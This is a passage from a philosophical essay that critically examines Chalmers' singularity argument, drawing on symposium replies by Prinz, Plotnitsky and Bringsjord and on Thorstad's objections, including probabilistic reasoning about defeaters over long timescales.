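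The human-advantage argument has another problem, because Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour. A person who answered a yes-or-no question every second for 80 years would give about 2.5 billion answers, or about 315 megabytes, which an ordinary computer could store and replay in order. Even a list of every conversation a person could have in a lifetime would be finite, though far too long to write down. Computability theory therefore can't rule out a Turing-level machine that behaves like a person for a lifetime. Building one might still be hopelessly difficult, but that is the kind of engineering problem Plotnitsky raised.

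In his last reply, Chalmers repeats his answer to Lucas and Penrose, that engineers could use whatever natural process gives people abilities that computers lack. This answers the claim that human-level AI is impossible, but it gives less support to the claim that such AI will arrive within centuries, because physicists would first have to discover the process and engineers would then have to learn to control it.

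Bringsjord and his two co-authors used nearly the same idea in the fideism chapter, but there the story about super-Turing minds only had to be consistent, while in the journal paper it has to be true. The journal paper's argument would have established far more if it had worked, but it was much easier to refute.

### Rejecting an argument without finding its mistake

Chalmers' conclusion follows from his premises, so his demand that sceptics name the premise they deny seems fair. But people often have good reason to reject an argument before they find the mistake in it. A pupil who reads the well-known algebraic "proof" that 1 = 2 and doesn't notice that one line divides by zero should still conclude that some line is wrong, because they are more confident that 1 isn't 2 than that every step is valid.

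A sceptic about the singularity can reason the same way. Someone who gives the conclusion a probability of 1% can't consistently give all three premises together more than 1%. At least one premise must then have a probability of about 22% or less, given the ones before it, since 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.01. The sceptic can therefore conclude that at least one premise is doubtful without knowing which.

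The source of the sceptic's confidence is less clear. The pupil can count apples, but nobody has independent knowledge that machines will never far surpass people. A sceptic could instead point out that changes this large are very rare and that philosophers can produce plausible arguments for false conclusions. Suppose that people can find an argument with no visible flaw for 90% of true claims of this sort and 10% of false ones. After hearing such an argument, someone who had thought a singularity 1% likely should raise that to about 8%, and someone who had started at 20% should go up to about 69%.

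So a person can listen carefully to Chalmers, find no error in his argument and still reasonably think a singularity unlikely, provided they have a reason for starting with such a low probability. But Chalmers thought a hundred people should be working on the subject if the chance were 1%, and 8% is well above that. Rejecting his conclusion this way therefore doesn't support the claim that the subject is a waste of time.

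Another method is to show that similar reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. Chalmers recalls that a teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion suggested a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect one, so the parody suggests that something may be wrong with Good's reasoning too, even if we can't say what.

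Chalmers considers the parody worth thinking about and suggests where it fails. It isn't clear that we could train a superteacher. Nor does it follow that a teacher who is 10% better will produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, because the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good can rightly answer that teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have, while a designer of AI can change the machine itself. But the dispute then depends on whether AI design also runs into diminishing returns, so the parody has led the sceptic to a particular premise.

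A more familiar reason for doubt is the poor record of similar forecasts. The science writer Michael Shermer (2012), in *In the Year 9595*, predicted that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". The blog post *Thoughts on Singularity* (2013) quotes Steven Pinker's 2008 remark that there is "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Pinker added that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, and gave domed cities as an example.

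Good's date of 2000 and Yudkowsky's of 2021 have both passed without a superintelligent machine, which counts against people who give dates. But the failure of a forecast after a few decades is little evidence against one that allows centuries. These failures also didn't test Good's mechanism, since no machine has yet reached the level at which he thought an explosion would begin. Pinker's remark is fair against anyone who offers only a vision of the future, but Chalmers gives premises and argues for them.

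The record of failed forecasts matters more if the new forecast uses the same method. In a Mind Matters interview, *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), Bringsjord said that predictions based on the speed of machines reflect "some kind of hardware fetish". He argued that the hard part is finding out which processes to run and describing them rigorously enough for a machine to run them. This is a good reason to distrust an extrapolation from faster chips, but Chalmers had already said that software was the bottleneck, so the two agree on this point.

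Schmidhuber thought that AI research was close to succeeding, based on his own "Gödel machines", a design for programs that improve themselves. Chalmers himself appealed to past claims in his reply. He wrote that he lacked the expertise to assess the argument fully, but that experience suggests caution when AI researchers make bold claims for their own frameworks. He also noted that working versions of these machines lagged far behind the theory. These are sensible reasons for doubt, but they don't identify a false premise.

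Chalmers also deferred to physicists on the physics in Tipler's argument. Tipler had argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable, because only intelligent machines could steer a collapsing universe in the way those laws require. Chalmers said he wasn't competent to judge the physics but expected most physicists to question some of the key claims, such as the claim that the universe must end in collapse. That was his main reason for caution, though he also questioned two of Tipler's later steps, which didn't depend on the physics.

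Everyone has to judge some arguments without checking them, since nobody has time to check every argument about physics, medicine and the economy. But this works best when there are experts to rely on. Physicists have studied black holes for decades. In 2012, few academics had studied an intelligence explosion, and the symposium's contributors disagreed about it. A reader could reasonably have suspended judgement, but couldn't have said that the experts had refuted Chalmers.

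The division of labour excuses some critics more than others. Greenfield was asked about a subject that touches neuroscience, and she commented on the part she knew, which is what we should want from a specialist. She had no duty to assess the amplification premise as well. Dennett has less of an excuse, because he was a philosopher who had written about machines and minds for decades and was one of the people others would have relied on to check the argument.

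### Defeaters and the long timescale

Prinz's prediction that there will be no AI++ didn't require any of Chalmers' premises to be false. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), Prinz called Chalmers' argument "compellingly simple" but complained that it "proves both too much and too little". He argued that it proves too much because, if the reasoning is right, a singularity has probably happened already.

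Prinz reaches this result through Bostrom's simulation argument. Superintelligent beings could run a great many simulated worlds, so simulated people would far outnumber real ones. If there were 999 simulated civilisations like ours for each real one, and nobody inside could tell the difference, the chance that ours is real would be one in a thousand. According to Chalmers, Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we built AI++ and became a threat to them, so we can predict that a defeater will occur.

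Chalmers is sympathetic to the simulation argument but not to Prinz's suggestion that our creators would destroy us in self-defence. He thinks superintelligent scientists would run millions of simulations at once, leave them unobserved, perhaps overnight, and then collect the statistics. An unobserved simulation would be little danger to them, so they would have no need to destroy it. That answers Prinz's suggestion, but the scientists may well switch us off anyway when they have finished, and nobody can say whether this would happen before or after we built AI++.

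Prinz also argues more simply that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may wipe us out first. Chalmers answers "perhaps so, perhaps not" and relies on the phrase "absent defeaters", which may make his conclusion too easy to defend.

A forecast with an exception can still be useful. If an engineer says a reservoir will overflow by Friday unless someone opens the gates, people learn what will happen if they do nothing. Chalmers' exception for defeaters is useful in the same way when the defeater is a human decision, such as a ban on building more intelligent machines. It is less useful when the defeater is a plague or a war, because people who want to predict the future also need to know how likely those are.

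Even with the clause, the conclusion could turn out to be false. Suppose that nobody has built AI++ by 2400, after centuries of peace in which wealthy laboratories tried hard to do so. No catastrophe, shortage or change of heart would explain the failure, and Chalmers would have been wrong. If there had been a long war or a worldwide ban, his conclusion would remain untested. It can therefore be refuted only if no such obstacle arises, and not within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

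Chalmers also relies on a long timescale. When Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon, Chalmers replied that he had been "counting on the centuries time frame" to make his premises more plausible. He said much the same about evolution. Its history is far more complex than a brain, but researchers need only a process that is similar in the relevant ways, and he would be surprised if they couldn't find one within centuries. That is reasonable, since 300 years allows a lot of time for research, but it also allows a lot of time for disasters. The table shows the chance that a defeater occurs, for different yearly risks. It counts only defeaters that last, since a war or a ban that delays research by 50 years may still leave time to reach AI++.

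| Yearly chance of a lasting defeater | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| 0.2% | 6% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 78% |

A longer timescale makes it more likely that people could build AI++, but also more likely that something will stop them. Only the first effect bears on Chalmers' conclusion, because the clause sets defeaters aside. If each of the three premises has a probability of 0.8, their joint probability is about 51%, and a 0.2% yearly risk of a defeater over 300 years lowers the chance of an actual singularity to about 28%. Prinz could therefore grant much of the argument and still reasonably expect no singularity. His case is weaker if progress is fast, because over 30 years the same yearly risk lowers the chance only to about 48%.

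Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but attacks the support for rapid growth. He holds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which amounts to starting from a low probability. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Research on computer chips, for example, became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that resources and physical laws impose limits, and that performance rises far more slowly than computing power. He objects that Chalmers' comparison between Turing and an average person draws on a single moment early in computing, before the easy discoveries had been made. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries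 may have been more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. These objections seriously weaken the case for the proportionality thesis, but don't show that it is false. How much they weaken the amplification premise depends on how far growth slows. By Thorstad's figures, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, well within the decades that Chalmers allows, but at 2% a year the same growth would take almost 350 years.
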